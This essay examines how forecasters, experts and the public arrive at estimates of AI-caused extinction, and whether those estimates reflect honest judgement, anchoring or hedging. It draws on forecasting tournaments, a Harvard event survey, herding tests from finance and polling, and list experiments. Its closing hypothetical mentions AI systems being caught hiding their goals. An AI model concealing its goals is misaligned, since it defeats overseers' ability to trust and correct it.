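*Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024) is an interview with the economist who led the project. Participants first forecast alone, without seeing anyone else's answers. They then joined teams of either superforecasters or experts and could revise their forecasts. Next, the organisers merged the teams so that the two groups had to work together. Finally, each team read other teams' forecasts and could revise once more. Teammates voted on who had given the most useful comments and explanations, and the winners received cash prizes.

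| Median chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 | Before seeing other forecasts | At the end |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 0.5% | 0.38% |
| AI experts | 6% | 3% |

The gap between the groups shrank from 5.5 percentage points to about 2.6. The ratio changed less, with the experts' median falling from 12 times the superforecasters' to about 8 times. Karger did not put much weight on the change. It was statistically significant by the usual test only if the forecasts were independent, and they were not, because the forecasters had spent months arguing in teams. He also thought that news about AI safety during those months might have reassured the experts.

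Dropouts may also have lowered the experts' median. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* noted that 51 percent of experts left before the end, compared with 19 percent of superforecasters. If the most worried experts were the most likely to leave, the median could have fallen without anyone changing their opinion.

The forecasts behind these medians varied enormously. Among the 88 superforecasters who answered the question about human extinction from AI by 2100, the highest estimate was about 100 billion times the lowest nonzero one, and some participants answered exactly zero. Nearly all of the 29 AI experts gave answers between 1 in 1,000 and near certainty, spread fairly evenly across that range. Everyone had received background information that included earlier expert estimates where these existed. If those published estimates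 had been strong anchors, the forecasts should have been much closer together.

The institute then tried a more intensive exchange with 22 people, chosen because they disagreed strongly. The worried group put the risk of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at about 25 percent, and the sceptics put it at 0.1 percent. Participants spent roughly 50 to 100 hours on the project. Karger thought they largely understood each other's arguments by the end, but their estimates changed very little.

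The researchers also looked for short-term questions whose answers might settle the dispute. The best one would close only about one point of the 25-point gap by 2030, according to participants' forecasts of how they would react. The groups were much closer about the next 1,000 years. The worried group gave a 40 percent chance to a broader set of bad outcomes, which included AI causing the death of half of humanity, and the sceptics gave 30 percent. Much of their disagreement was therefore about when AI would become dangerous.

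Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, suggest that participants sought evidence that confirmed their views, and did so more freely on long-range questions because they ran less risk of being embarrassingly proved wrong. As support, they report that people who were strongly concerned about AI made extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run. Those people also overestimated other participants' long-run forecasts. This is the false-consensus effect again, and it could keep a person's estimate high if she adjusts it toward what she wrongly thinks her peers believe.

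Several participants blamed the format. In the discussion of the institute's announcement, one said that feedback from teammates often took more than a week, and by then he had forgotten the subject. Another had never changed his mind much in slow comment threads and wanted calls where people could examine each other's assumptions. One suspected that strong team identities made people stubborn.

Peers may still influence p(doom). Most AI experts probably came to the tournament with an opinion, and the tournament could not measure what had influenced that opinion before June 2022. According to the same discussion, about 42 percent of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9 percent of superforecasters, so many of the experts may have read the same books and heard the same numbers. Karger remembered an expert who based a forecast on Toby Ord's *The Precipice*,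 and a superforecaster who replied that this was only one philosopher's opinion.

The tournament also lacked much of the social pressure that surrounds a public p(doom). One participant described his teammates as mostly anonymous usernames. Someone arguing under a username risks less by giving an unusual estimate than a well-known researcher does when talking to a journalist.

At least one participant copied other people's forecasts on purpose, which is deference rather than anchoring. A biology expert wrote in the comments on Astral Codex Ten that on the AI questions they "just went with what everyone else was predicting", since they had little to contribute.

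### Did the more accurate forecasters worry more?

By the middle of 2025, 38 of the tournament's near-term questions had been decided. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that superforecasters and experts did about equally well on them overall. If one group had been more accurate, forecasters would have had a good reason to defer to it. The similar records give us no reason to prefer either group's median for AI extinction, though the two medians differ by a factor of eight.

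Karger had expected a muddled result. In the 2024 interview he said that the participants most and least worried about AI had made surprisingly similar short-run forecasts. He compared the problem to looking at the start of a line and predicting whether it will stay flat or grow exponentially, since the two look alike at first.

On AI itself, participants underestimated how quickly language models would improve, and superforecasters did so more than experts, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. The models beat expectations on MATH (competition mathematics problems), MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) and QuALITY (a test of understanding long texts). If faster progress leaves less time to make AI safe, these underestimates are a reason to think that 0.38 percent was too low, but only a mild one, because a person can expect rapid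 progress and still think that people will keep AI under control.

### Percentages and odds

The tournament's organisers also surveyed the public and found a much larger anchoring effect. They recruited 912 college graduates through Prolific, a website that finds participants for studies. When the question asked for a percentage, the median answers were close to those of the tournament's participants.

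The researchers then asked the same people the question in a different form. They first showed them ten probabilities of other events, including a coin landing tails (1 in 2), a person ever dying from lightning (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). Participants then filled in the X in "a 1-in-X chance".

| Median answer from the public | Asked for a percentage | Asked for odds, after ten examples |
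|---|---|---|
| Human extinction by 2100, any cause | 5% (1 in 20) | 1 in 15 million |
| Human extinction by 2100, caused by AI | 2% (1 in 50) | 1 in 30 million |

The estimate for AI fell by a factor of 600,000 when the researchers changed the form of the answer and the numbers that people saw beforehand. They gave no argument about AI, so none could have caused the drop.

The answer format and the examples changed together, so we can't tell how much each contributed. The format alone probably matters somewhat. *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023) reports that people generally perceive a risk of "5 percent" as smaller than the same risk given as "1 in 20". So someone who wants to convey a slight risk may choose a lower probability when answering in odds. The examples could have a much larger effect, since they show people numbers in the millions. Readers of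 the institute's announcement disagreed about which change mattered more. One proposed a test in which some participants would see only common events, with odds between 1 in 2 and 1 in 100.

In a follow-up, the researchers removed the least likely examples, and several participants chose the lowest number that remained. Karger thought these people might be badly calibrated, or might only mean that the risk is very low. If they only mean that it is very low, they have no definite probability in mind and use the smallest number available. In the percentage version that might be 1 percent, which is 300,000 times as high as 1 in 30 million.

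This suggests one way the usual question about p(doom) could push answers up. Interviewers nearly always ask for a percentage, and 15 looks small on a scale from 0 to 100, though it is enormous next to the chance of dying from lightning. Karger made this point about Lina Khan's estimate of 15 percent, which she had offered as an optimist's answer. He thought it showed that very smart people can be miscalibrated about unlikely events. But she may have meant exactly what she said, since several people who work on AI would also consider 15 percent optimistic.

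Neither version of the survey shows what the public really believes, because showing people the odds of lightning strikes pulls their answers down, just as a percentage scale may pull them up. Even on the percentage scale, the typical answer for AI was 2 percent, so the scale alone does not bring most people into the middle range.

We also don't know how strongly the format affects specialists. An employee of the institute, speaking personally, expected a smaller effect in the tournament, because most of the experts had already formed opinions and superforecasters are used to probabilities. A critic agreed but pointed out that even if the format changed experts' answers a hundred times less than the public's, it would still change them by a factor of 6,000. At the time of the 2024 interview, the institute had not tried the experiment on experts or superforecasters.

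### One evening at Harvard

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, a 2026 study by Greg Kestin and Nate Soares, measured how the event changed the answers of people mostly outside the field. On 11 March, Soares spoke at Harvard for about 13 minutes about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Yudkowsky. Kestin, a Harvard physicist, then questioned him for about 35 minutes, raising counterarguments he had collected from colleagues and from people in AI safety, and the audience asked questions for another 13.

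About 180 people attended, and 89 of them answered the survey both before and after. The main question used the general wording of Grace and colleagues, with the added assumption that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded. The audience's mean estimate rose from 50.5 to 56.9 percent, and the median moved from the 40–60 percent option to the 60–80 percent option.

Most people did not change their answer. Of the 35 who did, 29 went up and 6 went down. People who knew less about the subject beforehand moved more.

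| Familiarity with the arguments beforehand | People | Went up | Went down | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

The one remaining person had never heard the arguments. The "expert" row covers only two people who changed their answers, and participants judged their own expertise, so we can't conclude that experts become less worried when they listen to Soares. The rest of the table fits the tournament's result that people with settled opinions barely changed them.

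The Harvard audience's confidence also rose, from 2.72 to 3.02 on a five-point scale, and it rose most among people who knew little beforehand. The students in Zurich had also become more confident after seeing other people's answers. The Harvard audience had better reason to become more confident because it had heard an hour of arguments and objections, but no one could check whether its new estimates were more accurate.

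The study cannot show how much of the change was anchoring, because no comparison group heard the same arguments from someone who thought doom was 10 percent likely. A newcomer may have found Soares's arguments convincing, absorbed the near-certainty in the title of his book, or felt that a polite audience should agree with its guest. The survey was anonymous, which would have reduced the pressure to be polite.

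The starting point was high partly because of who chose to attend. The wording about unimpeded companies probably raised it too, since a probability under that condition should be higher than an unconditional one.

The seven answer options may also have influenced people. Only two lay below 20 percent, and the middle one was 40 to 60 percent, labeled "roughly a coin flip". Someone with no idea could easily have started from the middle of the list.

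The options also make the results coarse. Kestin and Soares counted everyone in a range as being at its midpoint, so a person who moved from 59 to 61 percent counts as rising 20 points. Everyone who chose 5 to 20 percent counts as 12.5 percent, so a person who meant 6 percent would look like someone with a middle-range estimate.

### How the numbers travel

People who follow the AI risk debate usually see other people's estimates before they are asked for their own. Public tables and PauseAI's ranking list dozens, and journalists often recite a few famous ones before asking the next person. Researchers also pass estimates on. Kestin and Soares, for example, compare their audience's estimates with those of the researchers Grace and colleagues surveyed.

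Karger hopes that people in policy debates will use the tournament's figures as a reference point, saying whether they are more or less worried than the forecasters, and why. He compares the figures to the Survey of Professional Forecasters, which has collected economists' predictions of inflation and growth since the 1960s. Using the figures this way would make disagreements clearer, but more people would also start from a number and adjust.

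Published forecasts can affect the conclusions of later research. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* uses the tournament's forecasts to estimate whether faster scientific progress is worth the danger. The yearly extinction risk it derives from the experts' forecasts is 143 times the one it derives from the superforecasters'. Its author deliberately defers to the superforecasters and gives reasons, which readers can dispute. But Karger suggested adding more uncertainty to models of this kind, because nobody knows how much the forecasts reflect what participants believed and how much they reflect the way the organisers asked the questions. A reader who remembers only the paper's conclusion will not know that it depends on choosing the superforecasters' figure.

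In October 2022, Sam Clarke and a colleague asked 91 readers of LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum whom they deferred to most about when advanced AI will arrive. They most often named themselves and Ajeya Cotra, an Open Philanthropy researcher who had written a long report on the question. Both answers came up at least twice as often as any other. Daniel Kokotajlo, Paul Christiano, Yudkowsky and Karnofsky came next.

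The survey was about timing, not the risk of catastrophe, and anyone could take part. Still, these are probably among the people whose views on AI risk the community takes most seriously. None of the four who came next has an entry between 10 and 20 percent in the public table. If members of this community anchor on the people they trust, that should mostly raise their estimates above the middle range. Newspaper readers are more likely to have seen Hinton's 10 to 20 percent, so anchoring could pull the two audiences in different directions.

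The respondents who said they relied on their own judgement may also have absorbed other people's numbers. Someone who anchored on Cotra's forecast without noticing would honestly give the same answer.

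## How could honest agreement be told apart from copying and hedging?

The most direct test would be an experiment that varies who will see a person's answer and which numbers she sees before giving it. Hedging depends on the audience, so a promise of anonymity should change a hedger's answer, while an anchored answer should stay the same in private because it is sincere. The table shows what each explanation predicts for five kinds of observation, and its last column lists the explanations that each observation cannot distinguish.

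| Observation | Honest judgement | Hedging | Anchoring | Same prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anonymous against named answers | No difference | Named answers are closer to the respected number | No difference | Honest judgement and anchoring |
| Before and after seeing peers' numbers | Little change, unless the person defers to peers | Named answers move toward the numbers | Answers move toward the numbers, even in private | Hedging and anchoring, if answers are named |
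| Answers to different audiences | No difference | Answers follow each audience's respected number | No difference, unless the audience mentions a number first | Honest judgement and anchoring |
| Heaping on round numbers | At all round numbers | At respectable round numbers, such as 10 | At published numbers, which are mostly round | All three, in practice |
| New evidence about AI | Answers move if the evidence bears on the person's reasons | Answers move when the respected number does | Answers move too little | Hedging and anchoring |

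No row separates all three explanations, but an experiment that combined the top two could. Researchers would randomly assign half of the participants to have their names published beside their answers and promise the other half anonymity. Within each half, some people would see Hinton's 10 to 20 percent and others would see no estimate. If people hedge, the named answers should differ from the anonymous ones. If they anchor, people who saw Hinton's figure should answer closer to it, even when they are anonymous. If they do neither, all four groups should give about the same answers.

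The experiment would need many participants because p(doom) estimates vary widely. With a standard deviation of 23 points, as in the 2023 AI Impacts survey, it would need about 340 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a five-point difference between named and anonymous answers. It would also work badly on specialists, because most of them have already seen the widely quoted estimates.

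### The nearest thing to a comparison

No one appears to have published a study comparing anonymous and public p(doom) answers from similar people. The closest evidence comes from readers' comments on *Existential risk from AI survey results*, a 2021 survey by Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. He sent it to researchers at several organisations, including OpenAI, DeepMind and his own, and 44 answered anonymously. In one question, he asked how likely it was that the future would be drastically worse than it could have been because AI systems did not do what the people deploying them intended. The median answer was 30 percent and the mean was about 40.

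A commenter who had collected about 15 earlier estimates, most of them public, found that the survey's results were roughly the fourth highest. Bensinger suggested this might be because pessimists avoid giving public numbers, or lower the ones they give, since calling a risk likely makes someone sound like a "doomsday-prophet crackpot", while calling it unlikely but worth worrying about makes them sound like a sober scientist.

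The same commenter pointed out that three earlier anonymous surveys had given lower figures than Bensinger's, so anonymity alone can't explain his high results. One of them had 75 respondents, a median of 10 percent and a mean of 23, although its question covered more kinds of AI catastrophe. About 19 percent of Bensinger's respondents who named an employer worked at his own institute, compared with 2 percent in the other survey. His colleagues' mean answer was 80 percent, but the median was still 26 percent after excluding them and everyone who named no employer.

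The larger survey may also have lowered respondents' estimates. It offered 14 probability options below 10 percent and only two above 90, which could suggest that low answers are normal.

Another commenter felt uneasy answering the larger survey because it meant giving 65 percent to things that respected colleagues would probably put at 10, but gave their true estimates anyway. In conversations with people likely to be put off by high numbers, however, the same commenter had twice noticed themselves unintentionally giving unusually low probabilities that transformative AI would arrive soon. This is rare first-hand evidence of an estimate changing with the audience, although it concerns when AI will arrive and not whether it will be catastrophic.

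A third reader proposed asking people for both their independent impression and their all-things-considered view, which would help distinguish deliberate deference from anchoring. Someone who defers, as Hinton seems to, should give two different numbers, and other people's estimates should change only the all-things-considered view. If the person has anchored, those estimates will have changed the independent impression too.

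### How economists look for herding

Economists can test for herding among financial analysts because analysts publish forecasts that their rivals can see, and the outcomes soon become known. *Who herds?* (Bernhardt, Campello and Kutsoati, 2006) presents a test that compares each forecast with both the consensus and the result.

Suppose the average forecast of a company's earnings is $2.00 a share, but Carla thinks earnings are equally likely to be above or below $2.20. If she always publishes what she believes, earnings will be lower than her forecast about half the time. Suppose her typical error is 20 cents. If she moves toward the consensus and publishes $2.10, earnings will be lower than her forecast about 31 percent of the time. If she exaggerates her disagreement and publishes $2.30, they will be lower about 69 percent of the time.

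The test counts how often earnings turn out lower than forecasts above the consensus, and how often they turn out higher than forecasts below it. The average of the two frequencies should be 0.5 if analysts are honest, lower if they herd, and higher if they anti-herd, which means exaggerating their differences from the consensus. Averaging protects the test from surprises that affect everyone. An unexpected boom might reduce the frequency for high forecasts to 0.4 and raise it for low forecasts to 0.6, but the average would still be 0.5.

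Bernhardt and colleagues found that analysts anti-herd, meaning that they exaggerate their differences from the consensus. In *Housing Starts in Canada, Japan, and the United States*, Pierdzioch, Rülke and Stadtmann (2012) applied the test to more than 20,000 forecasts of new home construction and found anti-herding in all three countries. In Canada and the United States, forecasts were less accurate when anti-herding was stronger.

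Other tests give different answers. Jegadeesh and Kim (2010) found in *Do Analysts Herd?* that share prices reacted more strongly when analysts moved their buy or sell recommendations away from the consensus than when they moved them closer to it. This suggests that investors expect analysts to herd and discount their agreement. *Who Herds? Who Doesn't?* uses another method and estimates that more than 60 percent of analysts herd in their earnings forecasts.

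The results of herding tests also depend on which consensus the forecasts are compared with. Allayioti and Garratt, in *Herding in the foreign exchange market*, examined exchange-rate forecasts up to 2024. One kind of test suggested herding in 86 percent of cases when they used the current consensus, but in only 44 percent when they used an earlier one. News that reaches all forecasters in the same month could make them seem to follow one another. Overall, the results leaned toward anti-herding.

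None of these tests can be run on p(doom). Bernhardt's needs many known outcomes, and Jegadeesh and Kim's needs a market that reacts to each opinion. But some people who give p(doom) estimates have also made forecasts on questions that have since been settled, such as how well AI models would score on an exam by a certain date. Researchers could apply Bernhardt's test to those. If they showed herding, we would have more reason to suspect it in p(doom), though people may behave differently when nobody will ever check the answer.

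### Polls that agree too much

Opinion polls can look suspicious even before the election, because statisticians know how much they should differ by chance. Suppose 20 pollsters each interview 1,000 randomly chosen voters, and a candidate really has 50 percent support. The standard deviation of the polls should be

√(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 1,000) = 0.0158, or about 1.6 percentage points.

About 14 of the 20 polls should put the candidate between 48.4 and 51.6 percent, and about one should be more than three points off. If the polls' standard deviation is only 0.8 points, they agree too closely, since chance alone would produce so little variation in only about one of every 2,000 such sets of polls. Real polls should vary even more than this calculation suggests, because pollsters also use different methods.

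NBC10 Boston's *A lot of state poll results show ties* (2024), published before the US presidential election, compared 321 polls from the seven swing states, averaging 863 respondents, with the results expected if the races were exactly tied. About 11 percent should have shown a tie, but 21 percent did. About 10 percent should have shown a lead of more than five points, but only 3 percent did. The analysis suggested that some pollsters might be adjusting odd-looking results to protect their reputations, but that a more likely cause was that pollsters had started to use similar weighting. Weighting means counting some respondents more than others so that the sample matches the expected electorate.

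After the election, the American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR 2025) examined one candidate's lead over the other, which varies twice as much as a candidate's share because each point one gains is usually a point the other loses. For polls of 1,000 people, sampling error alone gives the lead a standard deviation of about 3.2 points. In the swing states, the observed standard deviation was 3.5 points in 2016, 3.3 in 2020 and only 2.3 in 2024.

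AAPOR then checked whether pollsters were copying. Pollsters can copy only polls that are already public, so a copied result should be closer to the polls of the previous week than to those of the following week. In 2024, polls were about equally close to both. Only one firm's results were significantly closer to the earlier polls.

Similar methods explained the agreement better. When AAPOR weighted all the raw responses the same way, by demographics and 2020 vote, the results varied much less, about as little as the published polls. AAPOR warned that pollsters who share assumptions can also share blind spots. Similarly, AI researchers who have read the same arguments, or who multiply probabilities for the same three or four steps, could give similar estimates of p(doom) without copying or hedging.

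### What p(doom) lacks

Nobody knows how much honest estimates of p(doom) should differ. We can calculate how much two perfectly run polls of 1,000 people should differ, because they differ only in whom they happen to reach. But two researchers with the same facts and the same reasoning could honestly both say 15 percent, while two who weigh the facts differently could honestly say 1 and 70. So we can't say that a set of estimates is too similar to be honest.

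Asking the same people again months later, without reminding them of their first answers, might give a rough benchmark for how much estimates should vary. If other people's judgements swing as much as Christiano said his own did, from 33 to 66 percent, answers should differ at least that much from one person to the next. If everyone's answers fell between 10 and 20 percent, we would have reason to suspect that something besides their own judgement was keeping them close. But people remember the numbers they have published, so the benchmark would have to come from people who have never published one.

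AAPOR's comparison of earlier and later polls would also be hard to apply. Several figures on the public list have no date, and an estimate could be closer to earlier ones than to later ones because AI changed before the later ones were made.

A wide range isn't a reliable sign of honesty either. *Herding in Probabilistic Forecasts* models experts who report a whole distribution instead of a single figure. In the model, experts who herd centre their distributions too close together and make them too wide. If p(doom) estimates work similarly, an answer like "5 to 50 percent" could come from honest uncertainty or from a wish not to stand out.

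### Drawing out unpopular beliefs

Survey researchers can use a list experiment when people might lie even if promised anonymity. One group of AI researchers would read four harmless statements, such as "I use a language model every day", and report only how many they agree with. Another group would read the same four plus "AI will probably cause human extinction". If the first group agrees with 1.9 statements on average and the second with 2.2, about 30 percent of the second group must agree with the added statement. Nobody can tell which individuals agree with it, unless someone agrees with all five.

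This privacy makes the results much less precise. If each person's count typically varies by about one, a list experiment on 1,580 researchers, the number in the 2024 AI Impacts survey, would have a standard error of about 5 points, compared with about 1 point for asking directly. With 75 specialists, the error would be about 23 points, which is too large to be useful. A list experiment also gives only the share of people whose private estimate is above some threshold, so testing thresholds of 20, 50 and 80 percent would take three separate experiments.

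A list experiment could still show whether many machine-learning researchers hide extreme views, though its results might differ little from those of direct questions. Graeme Blair, Alexander Coppock and Margaret Moor (2020) combined many list experiments on sensitive subjects and found that they usually differed from direct questions by less than 10 percentage points.

In 2004, the psychologist Dražen Prelec proposed a different method, the Bayesian truth serum. Each person gives an answer and predicts how everyone else will answer. People earn points for accurate predictions and for giving an answer that turns out to be more common than the group predicted.

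Suppose 30 percent of a group say that doom is at least 50 percent likely, but on average the group predicted that 15 percent would. Each of them scores the natural logarithm of 30 ÷ 15, or 0.69. If 40 percent choose 10 to 20 percent when the group predicted that 55 percent would, each of them scores the natural logarithm of 40 ÷ 55, or −0.32. Someone who believed doom was at least 50 percent likely but reported 10 to 20 percent would score about one point less than by answering honestly.

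A pessimist cannot know these totals in advance, but she has a reason to expect honesty to be rewarded. Her own pessimism is some evidence that other people who have read the same arguments are pessimistic too. She will therefore expect more pessimists than the optimists do, and should expect her true answer to be the one that is more common than the group as a whole predicts.

Leslie John, George Loewenstein and Prelec (2012) used the method to ask psychologists about bad research practices. They told some participants that more truthful answers would lead to larger donations to charity. In that group 1.7 percent admitted to falsifying data, compared with 0.6 percent of the others.

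The method works without anyone knowing the outcome, so it could be used for extinction. It would work best in a large anonymous survey with a few broad answer options, and it could penalise hedging. But it assumes that everyone starts with the same expectations about how opinions are distributed, which probably isn't true of pessimists and sceptics who mostly talk to their own side. It also rewards sincerity, not accuracy, so someone who had anchored on Hinton's estimate would score best by repeating it.

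### Did the numbers move as AI advanced?

The only test possible with public data is to compare what the same people have said at different times. Few people have given two dated figures, and most of them barely changed their estimate.

| Person | Earlier figure | Later figure |
|---|---|---|
| Dan Hendrycks | About 20% (two years before) | Above 80% (by December 2023) |
| Dario Amodei | 10–25% (October 2023) | 25% (September 2025) |
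| Elon Musk | About 10 or 20% (March 2024) | 20% (February 2025) |
| Geoffrey Hinton | 10–20% (June 2024) | 10–20% (December 2024) |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | 70% (2023) | 70–80% (April 2025) |
| Roman Yampolskiy | 99.999999% (March 2024) | 99.9% (June 2024) |

Only Hendrycks clearly changed his mind, which he did by the end of 2023. On a podcast, Amodei gave his range for the chance of something going catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilisation. He later told an Axios event that there was a 25 percent chance of things going "really, really badly". He may have become more worried, or he may have quoted the top of the same range. Yampolskiy's figures imply chances of survival that differ by a factor of 100,000, but he was probably expressing near-certainty of catastrophe both times.

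Musk's figure is the clearest sign of copying in the table. According to Business Insider, he said in March 2024 that he probably agreed with Hinton that the chance was about 10 or 20 percent. Hinton's range takes account of other people's opinions, so treating the two men's figures as independent middle-range estimates counts some of the same opinions twice.

The table can't show whether advances in 2026 changed anyone's mind, because none of the later figures is from that year. But in September 2026, after news of an AI proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, the developer known as 15 wrote that their p(doom) of less than 1 percent had not changed much. The next day they explained that they expect humanity to keep finding ways to intervene however advanced AI becomes. If that is their reason, they don't need to change their number when AI gets better at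 mathematics.

Someone who expected AI progress can also honestly keep nearly the same estimate after it happens. Suppose Dana and Eli agree that catastrophe is 16 percent likely if AI reaches some milestone by 2026, and 6 percent likely otherwise. Dana is 90 percent sure that AI will reach it, so her estimate is 0.9 × 16 + 0.1 × 6 = 15 percent. Eli thinks the chance is only 20 percent, so his is 0.2 × 16 + 0.8 × 6 = 8 percent. Once AI reaches the milestone, both should say 16 percent, which doubles Eli's estimate but raises Dana's by only one point.

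People who expected rapid AI progress had little reason to change their estimates when it came, unlike people who were surprised by it. Amodei, Musk and Kokotajlo have all long expected powerful AI fairly soon, so their steady estimates are weak evidence of hedging or anchoring. An estimate can also stay the same because new evidence cancels out, for example if AI improves faster than someone expected but is easier to control.

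Hedgers and anchored people would also give steady numbers. A hedger has no reason to change their estimate while the respected number stays the same, and someone can anchor on a figure they gave an interviewer years ago. A changed number doesn't prove honest updating either. Hendrycks was running the Center for AI Safety by the time his estimate rose, so the change could reflect his new colleagues as well as new evidence.

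We could learn more if people said in advance what would change their minds, as the worried and sceptical participants in the Forecasting Research Institute's follow-up project did. Someone who says 10 percent today could add that she would say 25 if AI systems in ordinary use were caught hiding their goals, and 5 if researchers found a reliable way to detect hidden goals. If either happened and she still said 10 percent, she would have to explain why.
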